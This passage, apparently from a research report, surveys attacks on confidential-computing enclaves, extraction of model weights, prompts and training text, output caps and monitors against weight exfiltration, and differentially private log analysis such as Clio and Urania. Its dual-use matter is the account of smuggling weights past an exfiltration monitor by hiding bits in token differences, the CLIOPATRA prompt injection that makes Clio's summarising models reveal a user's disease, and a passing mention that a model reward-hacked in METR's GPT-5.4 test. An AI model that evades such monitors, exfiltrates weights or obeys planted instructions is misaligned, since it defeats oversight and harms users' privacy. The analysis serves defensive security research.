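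These speed tests also did not check whether the protection worked. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, which stops a machine from loading unsigned software at startup, and they do not claim their setup was fully secure.

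## Attacks on trusted hardware and independent reviews of it

The people who measured enclave speeds assumed that an enclave keeps its data secret. Security researchers test that assumption by acting as a dishonest machine operator, and they have repeatedly found ways to break both Intel's and AMD's designs.

Most of the older attacks were side channels, which infer a secret from traces such as timing, power use or the parts of memory a program touches. *CacheWarp* (2024) notes that AMD accepts that some well-known side channels work against every version of its enclaves. The CacheWarp attack itself went further by letting the host silently drop some of a protected machine's writes to memory. SecurityWeek described two more attacks from 2024, CounterSEVeillance on AMD and TDXdown on Intel, both run by the cloud host, which enclaves are meant to keep out. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists another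 from that year, HyperTheft, which extracted model weights. Vendors often leave side channels out of their threat models, which define the attacks they promise to stop. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* covers a newer tool that traces which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses, and it classes all the tool's techniques as known and out of scope. In principle, such a trace could reveal test questions, because software looks up each piece of a prompt in a table before the model processes it.

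### Attacks through the memory modules

An enclave's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, but someone who can open the server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the modules. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. In late 2025, two teams published three attacks that needed about $1,000 of equipment or less.

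These attacks exploited the fact that Intel's and AMD's server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled value. Suppose a program keeps writing "yes" or "no" to one address. Someone watching the traffic sees only two scrambled values, but if she learns what one of them meant once, she can read all the rest. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older enclaves for PCs had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes. Server enclaves support up to a terabyte, which large models need.

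In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University monitored the memory traffic of Intel's SGX enclaves with equipment that cost about $1,000. Intel acknowledged that this could expose attestation keys. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost under $50, according to Keysight (2025). The board makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can read and change what an SGX enclave stores there. It also falsified attestation on AMD machines. The board behaves normally during the server's startup checks and then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", according to its designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

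Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. The WireTap researchers then developed TEE.fail, which extended their method to the DDR5 memory used in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with "UpToDate" status, so an evaluator who checked the firmware version would have found nothing wrong. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

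*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a DDR5 board that discards writes instead of reading data. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption does not check that memory is current. On Intel's TDX, the team used this to put a protected machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, but this board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

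Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current chips.

### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In January 2026, *StackWarp*, a paper from the German research centre CISPA, disclosed a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected machine. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025.

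Two attacks from ETH Zurich, Fabricked and Mior, misroute data inside AMD chips while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that under Mior, the startup checks pass even though the chip never sets up critical memory protections. Either attack lets the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Mior became public in November, the same week as Skyfall, an AMD attack that only reads data. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026), AMD planned to send server makers a platform firmware fix for Mior in December, so hosts would have had at least a few weeks to use the published attack.

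A flaw in older AMD chips undermines an argument in *Double Blind Evals*, that a machine with old firmware can't pass as up to date. Each AMD chip contains a secret root seed, and it derives a different signing key from the seed for each firmware version. In simplified form, the root is the seed for version 255, the highest possible, and each lower version's seed is a hash of the one above it:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ).

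Firmware at version 10 can calculate the seed for version 9 but not for version 11. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, using an attack whose decisive step they call BadFuse. Anyone who has the root can calculate the key for every version, and a later update can't make the root secret again. An evaluator could refuse all reports from Milan chips, but only if she knew about the flaw.

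| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker obtained | Vendor's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Brief physical access | Under $50 | Enclave memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access | About $1,000 | Attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
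| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD | Both: out of scope |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control of the host | None | Ability to run code inside the protected machine | Low severity, patched |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Protected memory, forged reports | Firmware update |
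| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | None | Root seed, forged reports for any version | Security notice on the first step of the attack |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host | Under $200 | Full control and forged reports on TDX, less on AMD | Both: out of scope |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Data in protected memory | Updates from August to November |
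| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host and its BIOS | None | Protected memory, forged reports | Updates from August to December |

All the software-only attacks in the table are on AMD. Intel's design may be stronger, but AMD also published part of its firmware code in 2023, which helped outsiders find flaws.

### Why a stolen key is worse than stolen data

A page of memory is usually 4 kilobytes, enough for about 2,000 weights at two bytes each. A thief who got one page of a trillion-weight model would have roughly one part in 500 million of it. Losing a page of test questions would be worse, since it would expose perhaps twenty short questions, but the evaluator could replace them.

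An attacker with a stolen attestation key can use any computer to sign a report, even one without an enclave. He fills in the software hash the evaluator expects, the nonce she just chose, and a public key he generated. She checks the manufacturer's certificates, the firmware version, the nonce and the hash, and everything matches. She then encrypts all her questions with his key, so he can read them. If he works for the model's owner, he can also send back any score he chooses.

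*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attacker who extracts the key from his own server and passes that server off as part of a trusted company's fleet. He doesn't need to go near the data centre that the user thinks she is using. The chip maker can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but the attacker has no reason to disclose it.

A stolen Intel key also makes the GPU's separate report useless. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and used a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. Both reports passed the checks, although the researchers' programs ran without protection. The attack worked without breaking NVIDIA's chip because the user relies on software on the processor to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same machine. The 2026 Gemini pilot used the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

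### Who holds the machine

Vendors exclude physical attacks because they expect servers to sit in guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the company running the data centre. In an evaluation, the exclusion matters most when one of the two parties holds the machine.

If the model's owner holds the trusted hardware, the evaluator's questions are at risk. The owner controls the building and the host software, which is all the access any attack in the table requires. Google was in this position during the Gemini pilot, so the evaluators depended on its honesty more than a valid signed report would suggest. A single employee might also act without the company's knowledge. Battering RAM's designers told SecurityWeek that likely attackers include rogue cloud staff, data centre technicians and law enforcement, as well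 as people who tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping.

If the evaluator holds the machine, the model's weights are at risk. The owner has much more to lose than an evaluator whose test questions leak, because weights are harder to replace than questions. A university or small nonprofit probably also has weaker physical security than a data centre, so burglars and foreign spies are a threat as well as the evaluator. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that secure hardware could let auditors test models without direct access to the weights. But they list protection from physical tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open problem, so an owner could reasonably refuse this arrangement for its best model.

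A cloud company with no stake in the result is probably the best host for most evaluations, since neither party can open the server. However, both parties need to know that the server is in that company's data centre, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. Sakurai proposes that the company sign a certificate for the unique ID of each of its chips. The evaluator then compares the certificate with the ID in the attestation report. A key stolen from a server outside the data centre fails this test, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's ID, which the cloud company hasn't certified. The comparison adds only about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its chips, and AMD lets cloud companies use signing keys that identify the company.

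These schemes still depend on the cloud company's guards and staff, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the company's machines. They also don't help when the model's owner runs the cloud. For example, someone testing Gemini is worried about Google itself, so a certificate proving that the server belongs to Google doesn't protect her.

The last option is for an intermediary, such as a government institute, to keep the machine on its premises. The intermediary may be more independent than a cloud company that has the model's owner as one of its biggest customers. But a thief could steal both sides' secrets from one place, and few intermediaries can guard a server as well as a large data centre can. The two sides could inspect the server together before the run, seal it and keep a camera on it, which would make it hard to insert a board unnoticed. The intermediary's staff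 could still attack the server through software.

### What independent reviewers examined

In 2025, Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, its enclave service for ordinary users. Anderson and colleagues report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review: 21 on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components, and 15 on the public report. The consultants' main findings included a way to identify users from the timing of their requests under certain conditions, though they thought it would be hard to exploit. Google said it was working on the findings and that traffic from many users already made the timing attack difficult.

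The review excluded the confidential computing platform, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP. Anderson and colleagues found strong protection against rogue administrators, but that protection depends on the platform stopping someone who controls the hypervisor. Fabricked and Mior later broke SEV-SNP on test machines from a similar position. Google's service wasn't necessarily vulnerable, because Google may have other controls on its host software. But the reviewers had no opportunity to find a flaw of this kind.

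Google's engineers reviewed AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX with access to hardware, design documents and source code. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) counts more than 30 vulnerabilities and confirmed issues across the two reviews, which were published in 2022 and 2023 respectively. Four years after the AMD review, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan chips. A review is good evidence that the vendor has heard about some flaws, but much weaker evidence that none remain. Google also isn't an independent reviewer for someone testing Gemini, its own model.

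### Enclaves compared with contracts alone

A properly configured enclave prevents many of the accidental leaks that a zero-logging contract can't. Anyone who used an interposer to read the questions would be cheating deliberately and risking a scandal. The contract also stays in force, so the evaluator can still sue if she finds out.

A researcher given false assurance probably won't find out, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. Readers may also treat a score with a hardware signature as proven. A researcher who has only a contract knows she is relying on a promise, but with a signed report she might send more sensitive questions or forget to ask who can open the server.

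Specialists seem to think the technology is worth improving. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority for AI security. Three of the team work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance among the advances that confidential computing needs. Neither document is evidence that current enclaves are secure enough for a particular test.

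An enclave lowers the evaluator's risk if she would otherwise have sent her questions through an API, but adds risk if she would otherwise have kept them on her own computers. She might sensibly use an enclave for a benchmark that she plans to replace next year, but refuse to use one on the owner's premises for questions about weapons, where a single leak could do lasting harm. The contract should name the chip generation, the minimum firmware version and the people who may open the server.

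## What permitted outputs reveal about weights and data

Even if the chips have no flaws, nobody opens the server, and the enclave releases only the result that both sides approved, that result still depends on the weights and the questions, so whoever receives it learns something about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of a model through its API, even though they assumed that the API leaks nothing through timing or any other side channel, which is what a perfect enclave would offer.

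### Recovering part of a model from its scores

A language model's final layer multiplies a table of weights, *W*, by a list of a few thousand activations to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the list has 8,192 activations, the 100,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent directions. A researcher who collects the logits from enough queries can therefore work out the length of the list, called the model's width. The researcher can also recover *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

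Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering one version's final layer would cost under $2,000.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer has 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs anyway to block the attack or make it more expensive.

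Outsiders can now make only rough estimates of a closed model's width, depth and total size. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that gives log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates, not for the alternatives. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. By also timing the responses, they estimated the depth and total size of models above 3 billion weights, with average errors of about 53%. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

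An enclave that released answers on a fixed schedule would hide the timing. It wouldn't stop another method Ellis and colleagues describe, which estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. Scores on any benchmark of obscure facts reveal this information.

### Copying abilities from answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, can copy an ability without revealing any weights. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an ability different outputs transfer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school maths problems, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies of the original model on the improved model's outputs. A copy trained on only the highest logits gained 12% of the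 improvement, one trained on all the logits gained 56%, and one trained on written solutions gained 96%.

The logits in this comparison covered only the prompts, while the written solutions included every step of the reasoning. The copies also started from the same model as the original, so a competitor with a different model might learn less. But the experiment still shows that hiding logits protects the weights much better than it protects the model's abilities.

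Some owners summarise or alter their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that change the output and found them generally insufficient. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites many reports of successful distillation in 2026. It argues that if an altered answer keeps the meaning of the original reasoning, an attacker can probably rebuild an approximate version of that reasoning.

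*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a defence is judged to work depends on how many queries the attacker is assumed to make, what data they have and how they use the API. In an evaluation, the parties can fix most of these in advance. An evaluator who runs 12,000 prompts once is a much weaker attacker than a company with thousands of accounts. If the owner already sells the same model to the public, the evaluator gets nothing that a paying customer couldn't buy.

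### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations can reveal a prompt almost completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and gives a method that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every token. In principle, the last token's activations alone are enough to recover the exact prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient method for this to future work.

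Even the last token's activations reveal a lot about a prompt, because they summarize all the earlier tokens. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from a single list of 2,048 activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, in tests that included medical conversations.

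A researcher who has a model's activations may be able to recover the text that produced them. That doesn't matter if she wrote the prompts herself, but if the activations come from users' conversations, the model's owner should protect them as carefully as the text. Averaging the activations over hundreds of conversations should make any one conversation much harder to recover.

The same leak can expose the evaluator's questions. An owner that deletes the text of a private benchmark but keeps the activations for safety monitoring may still be able to recover the questions, so a zero-logging agreement should cover activations too.

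### Finding training text

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It works poorly on large models, partly because training usually uses each text only a few times. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models with up to 1 billion weights. In practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick out the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

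*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers have turned to testing whole datasets, which combines many weak signals. The review *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) calls membership inference "markedly more effective" on fine-tuned models than on models with only general training.

Extraction goes further by getting the model to write out its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, produced all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word. The researchers mostly tried each book once, so the results may understate how much the models had memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation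 varied widely between books and models. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 seemed to have memorised most of several books.

A copyright holder may want a model's outputs to reveal training text, because that text is evidence that the developer used her book. An output check that blocks long quotations would protect the text but also remove the evidence. A program inside the enclave could instead compare the model's answers with the book and release only the length of the longest match.

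### Which kinds of access leak most

Carlini and colleagues compared how many queries they needed to recover logits from APIs that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. When the API also returned the five highest log-probabilities, each query revealed four logits. When it returned no log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many.

Gradients could reveal more about the weights than logits do. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients to copy a two-layer network almost exactly, but say such methods don't scale to commercial language models. A full gradient also contains one number for every weight, so it can be as large as the model. Researchers who need gradients would usually have to process them on the server and take away a summary.

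| Access | Research that needs it | What it reveals most easily | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | Benchmarks | A few bits about the questions or the model | Follows from the number of possible scores |
| Text | Behaviour tests, agent evaluations | Abilities and memorised text | Copy gained 96% of an improvement; two whole books |
| Logits | Studies of a model's confidence | Width and final layer | Commercial models in 2024 |
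| Activations | Interpretability | The prompt | Prompts of up to 4,112 tokens |
| Gradients | Tracing the causes of an answer | Weights | Small networks only |
| Fine-tuned variants | Alignment, tests for hidden abilities | The fine-tuning data | Stronger membership inference |

The owner's risk from a fine-tuned variant depends on who supplied the fine-tuning data. An evaluator who supplied the data already knows it, but if the owner used customers' conversations, the variant's answers could expose those conversations.

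### How far a cap on output goes

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 1 million megabytes. If a server can send out only 10 megabytes a day, sending out a full copy would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Output caps are attractive because this calculation holds however clever the thief is.

A thief could compress the weights before copying them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training to repair it, the model had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would shrink to 144 gigabytes and take 39 years to copy. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress to 0.1 bits per weight, which would reduce the time to about three and a half years, though the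 model would probably be out of date by then.

A public service can't use such a low cap, because it has to send customers their answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a service with enough traffic for a thief to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in about a day. They estimate that checking the answers for hidden data would extend the theft to more than 200 days. Anthropic already limits outbound traffic and expects the limits to eventually make it very difficult to steal weights undetected. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives only about a 25% chance that upload limits can cheaply stop every thief who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security.

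A research server has far fewer users, so 10 megabytes of output a day may be enough. That allows about 2,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, about 600 lists of 8,192 activations, or raw logits for only 50 tokens.

The cap of 10 megabytes a day is much weaker against smaller thefts. The final layer of a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes up 819 megabytes at one byte per weight, so a thief could extract it in 82 days. A competitor distilling the model could collect 75,000 long answers in a month. Leaking a private benchmark of 1,000 questions would use just over 1% of one day's allowance if each question compresses to 1,000 bits.

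Checking the answers doesn't solve the problem of short secrets either. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies a monitor that reruns each prompt on a trusted server, using the same random numbers, and looks for tokens that differ. Tiny calculation errors make some tokens differ even when nothing is being stolen, so a thief can hide data in these differences. The monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the random numbers, typically after 6 to 14 answers. But on one model, a thief who knew them hid 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering an alarm. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but a 1,000-bit question would take only 33,000.

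### What the defences cost researchers

Rounding a benchmark score limits how much information it can reveal, with little loss of accuracy. Reporting a score out of 1,000 to the nearest 10 cuts that limit from about 10 bits to under 7. The score changes by at most half a percentage point, which is less than the uncertainty from having only 1,000 questions. Rounding the model's weights is less useful. When Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA 7B at 8 and 4 bits instead of 16, their attack found the model's width just as easily.

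Adding noise does more damage to research. In preliminary tests, Carlini and colleagues found that adding noise to logits makes the final layer harder to recover but also makes the outputs less useful. The tradeoff is worse for activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* reports that even when a defence based on differential privacy added enough noise to seriously degrade the model's answers, an attacker could still recover text with a similar meaning.

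Aggregation protects individual prompts and answers, but it can hide mistakes. For example, reviewers of METR's GPT-5.4 test found reward hacking only by reading the transcripts.

Restricting features affects some researchers more than others. Studies that adjust a model's logits to control its writing or imitate fine-tuning become impossible if the owner removes that option. Carlini and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a query can adjust logits or return log-probabilities, but not both. Their attack was ten times cheaper when a query could do both.

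Strict limits on output can also change what the evaluator is testing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that a highly capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full response. Much less data would leave the protected server, but a benchmark run this way would measure the two models together.

Query logging could catch distillation, because many requests together reveal more than one does, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes. But a benchmark run also sends many unusual requests in a short time, so it might trigger a false alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set an earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, at least 98% of harmless streams of answers triggered one. Their own monitor, which combines evidence across answers, raised no false alarms.

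Logging also conflicts with the evaluator's wish to keep her questions secret. The detector could run inside the enclave, as Google's safety filters do, but the contract would then need to specify who may read the questions after an alarm.

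## Differentially private releases of platform data and chatbot logs

In February 2020, Facebook gave outside academics one of the largest social science datasets ever assembled, using differential privacy to protect the people in it. Chatbot companies have since faced a similar privacy problem with their usage logs, which are harder to summarise because they consist of text rather than numbers.

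### The Facebook URLs dataset

Social Science One, a group that arranges academic access to company data, negotiated the release so that researchers could study misinformation. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* explains that the group accepted differential privacy to satisfy Facebook's interpretation of privacy law. The group also urged regulators to protect such sharing or even require it, as the EU's Digital Services Act later did in part.

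The dataset lists URLs that people shared on Facebook and counts how many users saw them and how many interacted with them. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes breakdowns of these counts by month, country, age and gender, and in the US by the political pages people followed. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, Evans and King (2022) put the resulting table at more than 40 trillion cells.

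According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook included a link in the dataset if its number of public shares, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 5, was above 100. A link with 90 shares therefore had about a 7% chance of being included, and a link with 110 had the same chance of being left out. Facebook then added Gaussian noise to the counts, in amounts that depended on the type of interaction. It did not add noise to the web addresses themselves because users had already shared them publicly, but it removed patterns that looked like email addresses and phone numbers.

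The privacy unit was a single action, such as one person clicking on one link. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* says this lets users plausibly deny having taken any particular action and also gives some protection to each user as a whole. Someone who clicked on 300 links from the same extremist site would have much weaker protection for that habit than for any one click.

The noise matters most in small cells. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 10 clicks, and a link's 2,000 clicks are spread across 100 combinations of month, age and gender. The average cell contains 20 clicks, so the noise is half the size of the count, and some cells will have negative counts. But if a researcher adds the 100 cells together, much of the noise cancels out, and its standard deviation in the total is 100 clicks, or 5% of the 2,000. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) uses the data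 to estimate the popularity of whole news sources and concludes that the noise is low enough for those estimates to be reliable.

### Correcting for noise and missing links

Noise can also bias an analysis that uses the whole table. Suppose a researcher fits a line to shares against clicks, and the true slope is 0.5 shares per click. Click counts have a standard deviation of 20 across links, so their variance is 400. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variance by 100, which shrinks the estimated slope to 400/500 of the true slope, or 0.4. More data won't fix this, because every new row has the same kind of noise.

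The researcher can correct the slope because Facebook documented how much noise it added. She subtracts 100 from the variance and gets 0.5 again. Evans and King developed such corrections for regressions and descriptive statistics. They warn that uncorrected noise can shrink an effect, exaggerate it, or even reverse its sign. The corrected estimates are less precise, with larger standard errors. The *Statistically Valid Inferences* project page has free R software for the corrections, which Facebook has adapted for Python.

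Such corrections cannot restore the links that Facebook left out. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2021) compared the dataset with a smaller, representative one and found that the 100-share cutoff made news, including fake news, look up to four times as common as it was. For example, suppose news gets 100 million of every billion views. If the cutoff removes 20 million of those views and 780 million of the other 900 million, news makes up 80 million of the remaining 200 million, or 40% instead of 10%.

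### The missing American users

On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced a much bigger error in the American data. *Addendum to* the study of the cutoff says the company had accidentally left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data since early 2020. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a report that dozens of papers had relied on it, though the data for other countries was unaffected. Gary King, who co-chaired Social Science One, said some of the errors might cause few problems, but nobody could tell until Facebook supplied corrected data.

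The differential privacy may have worked perfectly, since it doesn't guarantee that the table includes everyone. The noise was far too small to hide the loss of half the users. Researchers missed the error because they had neither the raw records nor a second set of figures to check against. Engadget reported that the error was discovered because of a transparency report Facebook published in August 2021.

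An attested enclave wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have correctly run the agreed program on the incomplete table. The release lacked input verification, which a fairly simple audit could have partly provided. If an auditor had picked ten American users at random and checked whether the source table included their actions, the chance of finding all ten would have been about one in a thousand. Publishing totals from a separate internal system would also help, since outsiders could compare them with the dataset.

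### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's system for studying its logs is called Clio, and since 2026 also Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into a browsable map of topics:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details.
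2. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones using a standard method called k-means.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another model grades the summaries for privacy, and the system removes the ones that fail.
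6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad category such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right category. They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, using a broad definition that covered small groups, such as a business with 15 employees.

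Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy requires a limit on how much one conversation can affect the output, but when a model writes free text, one striking conversation could change a whole summary. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues, who designed Urania, add that Clio's protection depends on how well particular models follow instructions, so the protection may change when Anthropic replaces those models.

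*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn her disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, he submits 49 conversations that mention the same details, so that the system groups them with hers. Her conversation brings the cluster up to 50, but if it lands elsewhere, the system discards his 49. His messages also contain hidden instructions for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the second to include her disease in the summary.

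In the best case, the attack revealed the medical history in 65% of the targeted conversations, and it was almost never wrong when it named a disease. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on their own copy of Clio, with a mix of artificial medical conversations and real public ones. The attack succeeded less often when they increased the total to 100,000. Against the real service, an attacker might have to submit millions of conversations and would need enough accounts to pass the minimum. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several informal protections can fail together, but weak evidence that anyone could easily do this to a Claude user today.

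### What Urania adds and what it loses

Urania keeps the overall plan of Clio but limits each conversation's influence. It adds noise to the clustering and to the cluster sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary using only the most common keywords, with no access to the conversations. An instruction hidden in a conversation can therefore change only the five or fewer keywords that the first model picks for it.

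Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε totals in this table include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Share of topics covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
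| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the "high privacy" setting has a weak worst-case guarantee. With ε = 5, an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a conversation was in the data could become 99.3% sure that it was. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, not everything a user has written.

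The losses are uneven. Between the two loosest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops certain kinds of conversation first, though their test couldn't show which kinds. This is a serious problem for researchers studying unusual behaviour.

Urania looked better on other measures. A language model choosing between the two systems' summaries picked Urania's 62–70% of the time. But when it scored each summary separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so Urania's summaries may only have been slightly less bad. These comparisons also give little information about topics that have disappeared altogether.

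Better methods may reduce the losses. Cohen and colleagues, who designed Calliope, say that Urania sorts conversations almost at random when the privacy budget is tight, a problem that their keyword method avoids. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer strict differential privacy, including Urania.

### Google's study of image requests

In November 2026, Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which used Urania to study 2.1 million real Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. Google's rules on access to users' pictures prevented the team from studying the images directly, so differential privacy made the research possible. Nobody on the team looked at an individual user's prompt or image.

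The system produced about 800 clusters, including "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about how people wrote their requests. Nearly 80% of the conversations in the social media clusters involved pictures of people. The team kept only the clusters that matched trends it had already found in the press and on social media, so these conversations aren't a random sample of personal image use.

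Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. At that level, an observer who was 50% sure that a particular conversation was included could become at most 51% sure. This guarantee is far stronger than the one in the earlier test, where Urania lost most of its topics at an ε of 5.

Random sampling could explain much of the difference. If each conversation has a probability *p* of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample satisfies differential privacy with ε₀, then the whole procedure has

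ε = ln(1 + *p*(e^ε₀ − 1)).

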